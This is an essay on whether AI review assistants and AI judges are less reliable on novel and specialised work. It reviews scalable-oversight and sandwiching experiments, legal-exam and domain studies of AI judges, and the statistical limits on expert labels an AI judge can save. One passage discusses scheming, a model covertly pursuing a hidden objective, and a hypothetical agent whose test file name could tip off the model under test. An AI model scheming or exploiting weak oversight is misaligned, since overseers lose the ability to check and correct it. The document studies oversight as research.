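# Is AI Review Assistance Weakest on Novel and Specialised Work?

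## What is the argument, and what would make it true?

Organisations that build or use AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. If a model drafts legal briefs, for example, the people judging them need to know the law. During training, lawyers may grade the briefs against a rubric, and the grades feed back into the training. To test the model, lawyers may compare its briefs with ones their colleagues wrote, without knowing which are which. Once a law firm has adopted the model, one of its lawyers reads each brief and decides whether to file it.

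Such people are expensive, and there are few of them. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to grade AI work for training, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and advertises an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Testing also takes a lot of time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the everyday work of 44 occupations. Professionals compared AI-made documents with human-made ones, and each comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, testing a single model would take about 2,000 hours of professional time if graders did them one by one.

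A convenient unit for this cost is expert hours per judgment, the specialist time it takes to reach one verdict of a stated quality. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, builds nearly the same quantity into a simple constraint. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the reviewer's time per output at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only while

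V × L ≤ C

If V outgrows C, some outputs go unread or all of them get a less careful reading. Patent offices already face this problem. Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in November. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

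AI offers ways to lower L. A review assistant is an AI system that helps a person judge an output by finding evidence, writing criticisms or proposing a verdict. An AI judge gives its own verdict, and no person decides the individual case. Some organisations use confidence routing, accepting the AI's verdict when it is confident and sending the remaining cases to people. Researchers test these methods by scoring the verdicts against ground-truth labels, which are verdicts they take as correct, usually because an expert gave them.

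The early results look good. The AI judge that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with professional graders 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed 71% of the time. Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that two models can both rate an answer as balanced when a specialist would disagree.

One argument is that AI helps reviewers most with routine judgments (verdicts on common, well-documented kinds of output with settled standards) and least with frontier research, niche fields and outputs that nobody has seen before. If that is right, the average time saved overstates how much time AI saves where experts are hardest to replace.

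### Where the argument comes from

The worry is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of process plants and flight decks automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, much of which consists of emergencies. The operator has to handle these with skills that have faded from disuse, and training can only partly help, because unforeseen faults can't be simulated. In Bainbridge's words, taking away the easy parts of a job "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult".

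A reviewer who hands routine cases to an AI system is similarly left with the unusual ones, and gets less practice on the ordinary ones. But Bainbridge's point is about which tasks people keep, not how much a computer can help with them. She discusses that question in a good part of the same paper.

AI researchers took up that question under the name of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study it called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without contact with the experts, who only score the result at the end.

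Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model, small and unreliable by current standards. On exam questions, many of them from professional subjects, people alone got 57% right, the model in its best setting 66%, and people with the model 75%. A published estimate for experts was 90%. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit, the corresponding scores were 49%, 67% and 77%.

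People working with the model had done better than either alone, which was encouraging, but it is less clear that they had overseen the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants were more often right when they had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most often right when they had exchanged none. They suggest that this would fit a simple strategy in which participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise went with the model's answer.

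A made-up case shows how far that strategy can go. Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 60 from four options. The expected score is 55. Now let the person copy a model that is right 60% of the time on those 60 questions, and the score rises to 76. These figures are close to the ones Bowman and colleagues observed, and the person in the example has not checked a single claim. As models improve, the person contributes less and less, until the strategy amounts to accepting whatever the model produces. (Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the timed story, where participants had little knowledge of their own to fall back on.)

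Bowman and colleagues also acknowledged that the model had, to some extent, been trained for the task, because multiple-choice questions of this sort are common on the web. They expected oversight to matter most where a model does something substantially different from its training. So the suspicion that review assistance looks best on the material where it matters least was already present in 2022.

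### The four premises

The argument concerns two kinds of work. A specialised task belongs to a field where few people and few public texts hold the needed knowledge. A novel task is one whose output has no close precedent, whatever the field. With those terms, the argument breaks into four premises:

1. Review assistants are less competent on novel and specialised tasks than on routine ones.
2. Reviewers therefore gain less from assistance on those tasks.
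3. Those same tasks are the ones that most need experts.
4. Average time savings therefore overstate the savings that matter.

The premise about competence is only about the AI. Researchers can test it by giving an assistant matched sets of routine, specialised and novel outputs and scoring its verdicts against ground-truth labels. Equal accuracy across the sets would refute it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes the closely related claim that AI has overtaken documented expert performance on many bounded, well-specified tasks, while genuine novelty remains a human advantage. That claim is about doing the work, though, and judging someone else's work can be easier or harder than doing it.

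Even if assistants are weaker on specialised and novel work, reviewers don't necessarily gain less from them there. A contract lawyer who already catches nearly every faulty clause has little to gain from even an excellent assistant, while someone reviewing work in an unfamiliar field has a lot to gain from a mediocre one. Testing the premise that reviewers gain less requires comparing their accuracy with and without help on the same kinds of output. The premise fails if help improves their accuracy as much on specialised and novel outputs as on routine ones. Help can also make reviewers less accurate if they over-rely on the assistant, following it when it is wrong and judging worse than they would have alone.

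Either of two findings would undermine the premise about need. Damaging errors might occur mostly in routine outputs, because there are so many of those outputs. Or specialists might be no better than anyone else at catching errors in novel work, in which case sending it to them would achieve little. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Nine novices and six experts each ended up with an AI-assisted notebook that looked complete but contained a hidden circularity in its data labels. Seven novices and four experts missed it. The groups were too small to show whether expertise helped, but the results do show that an expert's approval doesn't guarantee that the work is sound.

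The last premise is a matter of arithmetic and depends on the speedup, which is the time a judgment takes without assistance divided by the time it takes with assistance, for work of the same quality. Records of expert hours would refute the premise if they showed a speedup on novel and specialised work at least as large as the average. The size of any overstatement depends on how expert hours are divided between the kinds of work and on which tasks went into the average. There is some reason to suspect the choice of tasks, because GDPval, for example, leaves out work that involves extensive tacit knowledge.

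### Three meanings of "novel"

In discussions of AI review, people call a task novel when the field is rare, when the problem is hard, or when the output has no precedent. These properties often occur together in frontier research, which is probably why people confuse them, but a task can have any one of them without the others.

Lojban is an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Recchia and colleagues used translation from it as a test task because their participants would not know the language. A beginner's sentence in Lojban is specialised, but it is not hard, and it has plenty of precedents in the few textbooks that exist. By contrast, a fault that makes a popular database crash once in a million runs may take a week to find, even though programmers who know the software are easy to find and have seen many similar faults.

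*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a good example of an output without precedent. An imagined AI research agent writes a test for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues a hidden objective. The agent saves the test in a file named scheming_test.py, where the model under test can see the name and learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The mistake is in ordinary programming and takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer looking for the mistakes people make may not think to check the file name. Bowkis and colleagues call errors of this type "alien mistakes".

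The distinction matters because an assistant would struggle with each task for a different reason. In a rare field, it has had few texts to learn from, and the right reference books might be enough to help. A hard problem requires a long chain of reasoning in which any step can fail. With an unprecedented output, the assistant may have all the knowledge it needs but no standard to compare the output with. An experiment on Lojban, a rare field, therefore gives little information about alien mistakes.

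How easy an output is to check is a separate matter. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts agree, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear. A formal proof, written so that a program such as Lean can check every step, is at the crisp end even if the theorem is new, difficult and of interest to very few people. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe is at the fuzzy end. They argue that human judgment is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and give the historical example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Studies of review assistance normally use the expert's verdict as the yardstick, so if experts share a mistake, an assistant will score better by repeating it than by avoiding it.

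### Weak compared with whom, and measured how

An assistant is weak in absolute terms if its verdicts are often wrong, and weak in relative terms if they are wrong more often than those of the available reviewer. Suppose an assistant is right on 65% of two-option Lojban questions and 92% of questions about routine contracts. It is much weaker on Lojban in absolute terms. But the reviewer available for Lojban may not know the language and be right only half the time, while the lawyer available for contracts is right 97% of the time. Relative to these reviewers, the assistant is strong on Lojban and weak on contracts. If a fluent Lojban speaker who was right more than 65% of the time replaced the first reviewer, the same assistant would be weak on Lojban relative to the new reviewer.

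The same issue arose in the sandwiching experiment. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants from the results because those two outperformed the model without assistance. One of them scored 84% on the exam questions unaided. The exclusion made sense for their purpose, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. But it also made it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help, as they acknowledge, and those are the cases that bear on experts.

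An assistant that is worse than an expert can still help the expert. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People and AI systems together generally did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI system, but generally did worse than the AI system alone when it outperformed the people. A plausible explanation is that people who know more than the assistant can tell which of its suggestions to ignore.

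Averages can also hide useful differences. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three human raters with an AI model on 3,957 safety-related questions. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for the committees and 65.3% for the model. Yet on 12.7% of the questions the committees were right and the model was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Exploiting such differences may be difficult, since the raters corrected fewer of the model's errors when they had assistance.

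None of these figures measures time, and an assistant can improve accuracy without saving time, or save time while reducing accuracy. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues gained about 18 percentage points on the exam questions, but their conversations with the model averaged 10.9 turns per question, which is unlikely to have saved them time. A reviewer who accepts the assistant's verdict at a glance, on the other hand, may save an hour but do a worse job. The definition of speedup therefore holds quality fixed.

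An expert who does not trust the assistant may save no time. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

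## Are AI judges less reliable on rare and new subjects?

Studies of AI judges tend to cover either specialised or novel work, and rarely compare both with routine work. They support the claim that AI judges are less reliable on such work when the judges are small or older models, or when the work is judged by unwritten standards. The support is much weaker for the strongest current models on specialised questions with settled answers, and some results suggest the opposite.

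An AI judge could do worse on unusual subjects for several reasons, which are worth separating because a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Rare facts

A language model remembers a fact more reliably the more often its training text repeats it. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts the long tail. *RPDR* (2026) presents a method for answering questions about them, and counts a question as long-tail when its subject appears less often than a chosen threshold. According to earlier work it cites, even large models remember such facts poorly and tend to confuse them with better-known ones.

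Mix-ups are a particular problem in a judge. A model that has confused a rare disease with a common one may reject a correct claim or accept a false one with full confidence, whereas a model with no information about the rare disease might at least mark the claim as uncertain.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as particularly effective for rare facts that emerged after a model's training ended. But search systems can favour documents on common subjects, and extra documents often reduce accuracy on questions the model would have got right from memory. Models can also have trouble when the documents contradict each other.

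Letting AI models search legal sources had uneven effects in a test on Polish public procurement law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. On multiple-choice questions from earlier years, GPT-4.1 scored 77.9% from memory and 88.4% with an elaborate search system covering past rulings and legal commentary. On the 2025 exam, the same system raised its score only from 72% to 74%, while a much simpler search of the statutes raised it to 84%. With that simple search, Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 64% to 54%.

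The 2025 exam had 50 questions, so each answer was worth two percentage points and these differences are imprecise. Still, members of the examining jury suspected that a person with the statutes to hand would have got everything right, while having the right document in a database evidently did not guarantee a correct answer.

### Unwritten conventions

Retrieval can only find information that someone has written down. Much of what specialists know about good work in their field is never published, and they may not agree on it.

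In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 Thai bar exam essay answers out of ten. Every marker had the question, the official marking regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

Three examiners disagreed on how to mark three answers to a company law question. Each answer reached the right conclusion but left out the section of the law that is decisive in the model answer. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 mark, and one with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. The regulation doesn't specify which of these applies when an answer leaves out the decisive section. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

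The AI judges had the legal knowledge. The three that the researchers examined most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, named the missing section every time. Yet 22 of the 26 AI judges gave these answers an average score of 5 or more, close to the lenient examiners. Three others scored them between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano scored close to the strict examiner, and it did so on two of the three answers.

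Both readings of the regulation are defensible, so the AI judges did not make an error. But if a small field accepted only the strict reading, almost all the judges would make the same mistake, and a panel of ten would be little better than a single judge.

Longer reasoning is unlikely to help, because the convention doesn't follow from anything in the judge's input. Someone in the field has to decide what the rule is and add it to the marking criteria. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* gives the same advice after testing AI judges on sentences from daily drilling reports, a niche industrial document. Larger judges were more consistent, while smaller ones mishandled numbers and terminology even with structured criteria. Writing down a field's norms takes expert time, and the norms that need writing down are often the ones AI reviewers of research papers miss.

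### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* a strong link between an AI judge's ability to answer a question and its ability to grade other models' answers to it. A judge could agree well with human graders on average but still grade poorly on the questions it couldn't answer.

A simplified model gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose that a judge works out its own answer to each question and accepts an output only if the two match. Let p be the chance that the judge's answer is right, q the chance that the output is right, and m the chance that two wrong answers are the same. If the judge's success doesn't depend on the output's, its verdict is correct with probability

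p + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − m)

Suppose 80% of outputs are right, and when the judge and the output are both wrong, they give the same answer half the time. A judge that can answer 95% of routine questions then gives a correct verdict about 96% of the time. In a niche field where it can answer only half the questions, that falls to 55%, while accepting every output without reading it would be correct 80% of the time. Most of the judge's mistakes in the niche field are rejections of correct work, which an expert then has to recheck.

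Real judges also weigh how well an answer is argued, so the model is probably too harsh. But it does explain why giving the judge a correct answer for comparison, called a reference answer, should help so much, because this in effect sets p to 1. Krumdick and colleagues found that a weaker judge with good human-written reference answers agreed with people more than a stronger judge with AI-written ones. However, an expert has to write the reference answer, which limits how much expert labelling the judge can save, and for a new research result there may be nobody who could write one.

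Reference answers also work best when the answer is short. In the written part of the Polish exam, candidates draft a legal judgment on a set of facts. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the three models' drafts using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and compared its marks with the examining committee's.

| Author of the draft | Committee's mark (out of 100) | GPT-4o's mark (out of 100) |
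|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The scores differed most on the use of legal provisions. The committee gave all three drafts 0 out of 30 because they misapplied the law or cited provisions that did not exist. GPT-4o gave each draft 28. The drafts by the two larger models were well written, and even the committee had at first taken them for sound legal work. GPT-4o seems to have scored them on that first impression, although it had the material needed to correct it.

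The committee published one joint mark for each draft, so we can't tell how far its members differed, but only enormous differences could explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the sample was only three drafts, so the result is better evidence that a judge can ignore a reference answer than of how often current judges do.

The Thai study is a more recent test of whether skill at a task carries over to judging it. Eight of its 26 AI judges had also sat the exam, and the examiners did not know that any candidate was an AI. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that a model's exam mark does not predict its behaviour as a judge. However, they measure how much more closely a judge follows the two lenient examiners than the strict one, rather than how well it judges.

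The three AI judges that scored highest on the exam also had the highest average correlations with the three examiners. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30 and had average correlations of 0.68 and 0.64. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16 and had an average correlation of 0.57. The other five scored 12 or less, with average correlations between 0.27 and 0.55. With eight models and 15 essays, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a judge needs to understand the subject even when it has a model answer.

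Longer reasoning could help by letting a judge work out the answer itself, but there is little evidence on this for specialised judging. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked their AI judges for a mark and a justification in one pass, and acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning, repeated votes or access to the legal code might improve the results. More reasoning should help with hard problems, where the answer follows from what the model has already learned, but less in a rare field, where the model may lack a fact it needs.

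### Unfamiliar answers and questions

Many organisations train their own judges by fine-tuning a fairly small model, which means training it further on examples of correct verdicts. Such a judge learns from the answers of models in use at the time, and those models are soon out of date.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, distinguishes two kinds of novelty. A judge may face familiar kinds of question with answers from a newer, stronger model, or questions that were not in its training data.

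The researchers fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and one with 24 billion, Mistral-Small-24B. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields including law, business and psychology. The weak answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the strong answers from newer or larger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

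Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge couldn't just learn which model to prefer. The judge had to pick the right answer twice, once in each order, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers also kept each judge's own answers out of its training data, because earlier work had found that models struggle to tell their own right answers from their own wrong ones.

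They used three training methods. The first taught the judge to imitate correct verdicts and their explanations, the second taught it to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones, and the third combined the two. The ranges below are in percentage points and show the variation across judges and methods.

| Change | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judging strong answers after training on weak ones | −0.9 to −6.2 | −0.1 to −1.8 |
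| Judging unseen questions instead of seen ones | +0.6 to −10.2 | about −1 to −4.5 |
| Retraining on strong answers, then judging strong answers | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |

Every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers. Much of the drop may be due to a better model's mistakes being harder to spot, rather than to unfamiliarity. In mathematics, the three judge models already did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the strong answers before they were fine-tuned on anyone's answers.

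Unfamiliarity plays some part, because retraining on strong answers helped. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B with the combined method, whose accuracy on strong answers to unseen mathematics questions rose from 53.3% to 60.9%. Retraining had a smaller and mixed effect on the same judges' accuracy with weak answers, so they had learned something specific to the newer, strong answers. For two of the three models, training the old judge a little further on strong answers worked about as well as training a new one.

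The drop on unseen questions is better evidence for the premise. Before fine-tuning, the models' scores on the two sets of mathematics questions differed by less than two points, so the unseen questions were not much harder. After fine-tuning, accuracy was higher on the seen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest model, Mistral-Small-24B, had the largest gap, at 10.2 points, but was also the most accurate judge on unseen questions, at 71.4% in its best result. Greater size raised accuracy but did not remove the advantage of having seen the question.

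These judges are still very small, so their results may not carry over to the strongest general-purpose models, which know far more and often judge without any special training. The novelty was also mild. An unseen olympiad problem is a new example of a very familiar type, and the researchers dropped any question that a model always got right or always got wrong, which removed many of the hardest ones. If anything, a research output with no precedent should be harder to judge than these problems, but that is an extrapolation, and the experiment can't show how much harder.

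AI judges may also be biased against unfamiliar writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that AI judges recognise and favour text they have generated, and that later work linked this preference partly to how familiar the text is. A judge that favours familiar text would mark down an unusual output whatever its merits. Retrieval would not correct this bias, and a reference answer might make it worse if the judge rewards outputs for resembling the reference.

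### Agreement with specialists

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a 2023 finding that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences on general chat over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

AI judges looked less reliable on specialised subjects. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers in their own fields. The AI judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences in 68% of cases and with the psychologists' in 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

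These figures, which people often quote to show how badly AI judges do in expert fields, are hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree. If dietitians agree with each other about as often as the professionals in GDPval did (71%), 68% is close to the most that any judge could achieve. The AI models are also two years out of date.

More recent studies report both kinds of agreement. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 questions about business decisions in Europe from 47 specialists, who drew on cases they had worked on. A question could depend on a practical local detail, such as when a German company has to consult its works council. Two specialists independently ranked six AI models' answers to each question, scored them for quality, and marked them against a checklist the question's author wrote. Then an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, did the same.

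Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For overall preference, tau was 0.47 between the AI judge and an individual specialist, and 0.34 between two specialists. If there were no ties, the AI judge and a specialist put about 74% of pairs in the same order, and two specialists about 67%.

| Work judged | Measure | AI judge and expert | Two experts |
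|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents (GDPval) | Share of identical verdicts | 66% | 71% |
| Business decisions, overall preference (Arnal and colleagues) | Kendall's tau | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Business decisions, checklist (Arnal and colleagues) | Kendall's tau | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Thai bar essays, three main AI judges (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) | Average correlation of marks | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On these figures, AI judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, and somewhat more often on business decisions. If AI judges were generally poor in specialised fields, their agreement with experts should be clearly lower than the agreement among experts.

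Arnal and colleagues warn against reading their result this way. Their AI judge exaggerated the differences between models. It scored the best model, Claude Fable 5, at 4.54 out of 5 for quality, compared with the specialists' 4.14, and the worst, Mistral Large, at 2.72, compared with their 3.04. They argue that this inflates the agreement, but stretching the scores can't do so by itself, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers. However, a judge could do well by identifying answers from generally strong models and ranking those first every time, without assessing the particular advice. Such a judge would be least useful when two answers are close in quality, or when a strong model makes an uncharacteristic mistake.

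The Thai figures require similar caution. They come from only three examiners and 15 essays, and the weakest AI judges did much worse than the average in the table. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini's marks were negatively correlated with those of two of the three examiners. The model gave high marks to almost any answer with the right conclusion.

Agreement among AI judges can be misleading too. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the three main AI judges scored 0.77 and the three examiners 0.36. Nearly all of that gap came from the disputed question on company law. On the other two questions, both groups scored 0.75. When the researchers removed the model answer, the AI judges' agreement fell to 0.47, so much of their consistency had come from comparing against the same answer.

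### Results that point the other way

Tests of specialist knowledge fit the premise even less well. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

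The AI system did three points better on the hard cases than on the other set, while the physicians did 11 points worse, so the system's lead over them grew from 33 points to 47. The three-point rise means little, and the two sets of cases may differ in more than difficulty. But if the system were seriously weak on unusual diseases, these figures would probably show it.

Specialists are a tougher comparison than generalists, since a hospital would normally send a patient with a suspected rare disease to a specialist. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took a 2025 virology test.

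This is probably because a subject can be well documented even if most educated people can't understand it. Very few doctors will ever see some of the diseases in a medical journal, but the journal describes them in detail and a model can learn from every issue. The number of people who can practise a specialism is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI judge will understand it. It is more plausible that AI judges are less reliable in fields that have produced little text, or whose important knowledge passes from person to person.

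Scores on diagnoses and exams are still imperfect evidence about reviewing. A high score makes it more likely that a judge knows the right answer to compare an output with. But a test-taker starts from the facts of the case, while a reviewer starts from someone else's conclusion and an argument for it. That argument may be persuasive and wrong, as the Polish legal drafts were. A reviewer also has to check more than the conclusion. A medical report can name the right disease but recommend a dangerous dose, and it would still pass a test that scores only the diagnosis.

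Test questions are also a selected sample, because their writers need to know the answers. A published case may have baffled the doctors who first saw it, but somebody solved it before it became a test question. Such cases are rare and hard, but not unprecedented. High scores on them are evidence against the premise for specialised tasks, but barely weaken it for novel ones, where experts may not yet agree on the right answer.

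Test scores can also understate how well an AI judges. In the study of business decisions, the best model met the specialists' standard on only 56.9% of the questions, while answers written by specialists met it 92.4% of the time on a subset of 33 questions. An AI judge still ranked the models' answers much as the specialists did. It had an expert's checklist for each question, listing five to ten things a good answer should contain.

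## How much expert labelling can an AI judge save at the frontier?

An AI judge can agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other and still save few of their labels, so an organisation testing a new model may still need most of its experts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of expert labels needed to estimate the model's average score.

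This limit matters most for the newest models, which may well be better than any available judge. "Frontier" here means only that the model is better than its judge, whether the subject is routine, specialised or novel.

### Correcting a biased judge

Suppose a company has 10,000 answers from a new model and wants to know what share are right. Experts check 100 randomly chosen answers, and an AI judge checks all 10,000. The judge accepts 84% of them, but it may be too lenient or too strict, and more verdicts would not fix that.

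The company can use the expert labels to estimate the judge's bias. If the judge accepts 88 of the 100 labelled answers and the experts accept 82, the judge is too lenient by six points on this sample, so the company subtracts six points from 84% and gets 78%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many random samples.

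The same correction can start from the experts' figure of 82%. The judge accepted 88% of the sample but only 84% of all the answers, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest, and the experts' figure should come down by four points, to 78%. That reduction is too large if the judge's verdicts are only loosely related to the experts', so a refined version multiplies it by a weight, λ, which is smaller for weaker judges.

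The company needs new expert labels for each model, because the judge's bias can change from one model to the next. In the worst case, the judge ranks the models in reverse order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra right answers as mistakes, so it ranks the best model last.

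### The best possible saving

Let s be the expert's verdict on an output and j the judge's, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If there are enough AI verdicts, the company knows the judge's overall average almost exactly, and the only remaining error comes from averaging s − λj over the n labelled outputs. The usual measure of this error is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the true value:

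variance = (Var s − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var j) / n

Cov(s, j), the covariance, measures how much the two verdicts rise and fall together. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(s, j) / Var j, which gives

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var s / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts. It is 1 if they always match and 0 if the judge's verdict carries no information about the expert's. With expert labels alone, the variance would be Var s / n. So n expert labels plus the judge give the same variance as n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels alone, and the best possible saving factor is 1 / (1 − ρ²). At best, the company can skip a share ρ² of the labels, so a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of them.

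Dorner and colleagues showed that no other unbiased method can do better if it uses only the right-or-wrong verdicts and ignores the content of the outputs. They revised the paper in January 2026 to specify that the labelled outputs must be a random sample.

The saving cannot exceed ρ², however many outputs the AI judges, and the company will save less than that if the AI judges too few. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the example of a study that would need 200 human ratings without AI. If ρ² is 0.7, the study needs 65 human ratings when the judge rates 2,000 outputs, and at least 60 however many it rates. This is a further problem for novel work, since there may not be thousands of similar outputs to judge.

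### Agreement and savings

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and three judges each check its answers. The first judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. The second also accepts 90% of the right answers but rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. The third accepts every answer.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Expert labels saved (ρ²) | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
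| Rejects 70% of wrong answers | 86% | 34% | 1.51 |
| Rejects 40% of wrong answers | 80% | 11% | 1.12 |
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0% | 1.00 |

To get these figures, let b be the share of answers that are right, p the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and a the share of all answers that it accepts. Then

ρ² = b(p − a)² / [(1 − b) a(1 − a)]

The first judge accepts 90% of the 80% that are right and 30% of the 20% that are wrong, so a is 0.78 and ρ² is 0.34. For the second judge, a is 0.84 and ρ² is 0.11. (The formula doesn't work for the third judge, but verdicts that never vary can't provide any information.)

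The second judge's agreement with experts is six points lower than the first's, but its saving is two thirds smaller. Four fifths of the answers are right, so a judge can agree with experts most of the time just by accepting most answers. This problem gets worse as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge will agree with experts 90.5% of the time. The judge's average will also be correct, but it saves no labels because the company can't know this without checking the average against expert labels.

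Balanced agreement, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, is a better guide. It is 80% for the first judge, 65% for the second and 50% for the third. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by this kind of measure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which none of the three judges reaches.

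By these formulas, even an AI judge as good as an expert can't replace many expert labels in specialist fields where experts often disagree. On OpenAI's test of office documents, the AI judge agreed with professionals 66% of the time. If every comparison had a winner and each side won half of them, ρ would be 0.32 and the judge would save about 10% of the labels. A second professional, agreeing 71% of the time, would save only 18%.

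### Why the factor cannot exceed two

The main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. Under those conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so the saving factor is at most two.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. An answer with probability x of being right has variance x(1 − x), which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.25 for a coin flip. Before the judge scores them, each answer has a 90% chance of being right and so a variance of 0.09, and the variances of all 1,000 answers add up to 90.

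A judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes. It saves the most labels if it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. The 800 answers it accepts are then certain to be right, and each of the 200 it rejects has a 50% chance of being right. This reduces the total variance from 90 to 50. The number of labels needed is proportional to the total variance, so it falls by a factor of 1.8.

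For a model that is right a share b of the time, a judge can reduce the expert labelling needed by a factor of at most 2b, which approaches two only as the model approaches perfect accuracy. For the model that was right 80% of the time, the cap is 1.6. The judge that rejected 40% of wrong answers, which meets the theorem's conditions, achieved a factor of only 1.12.

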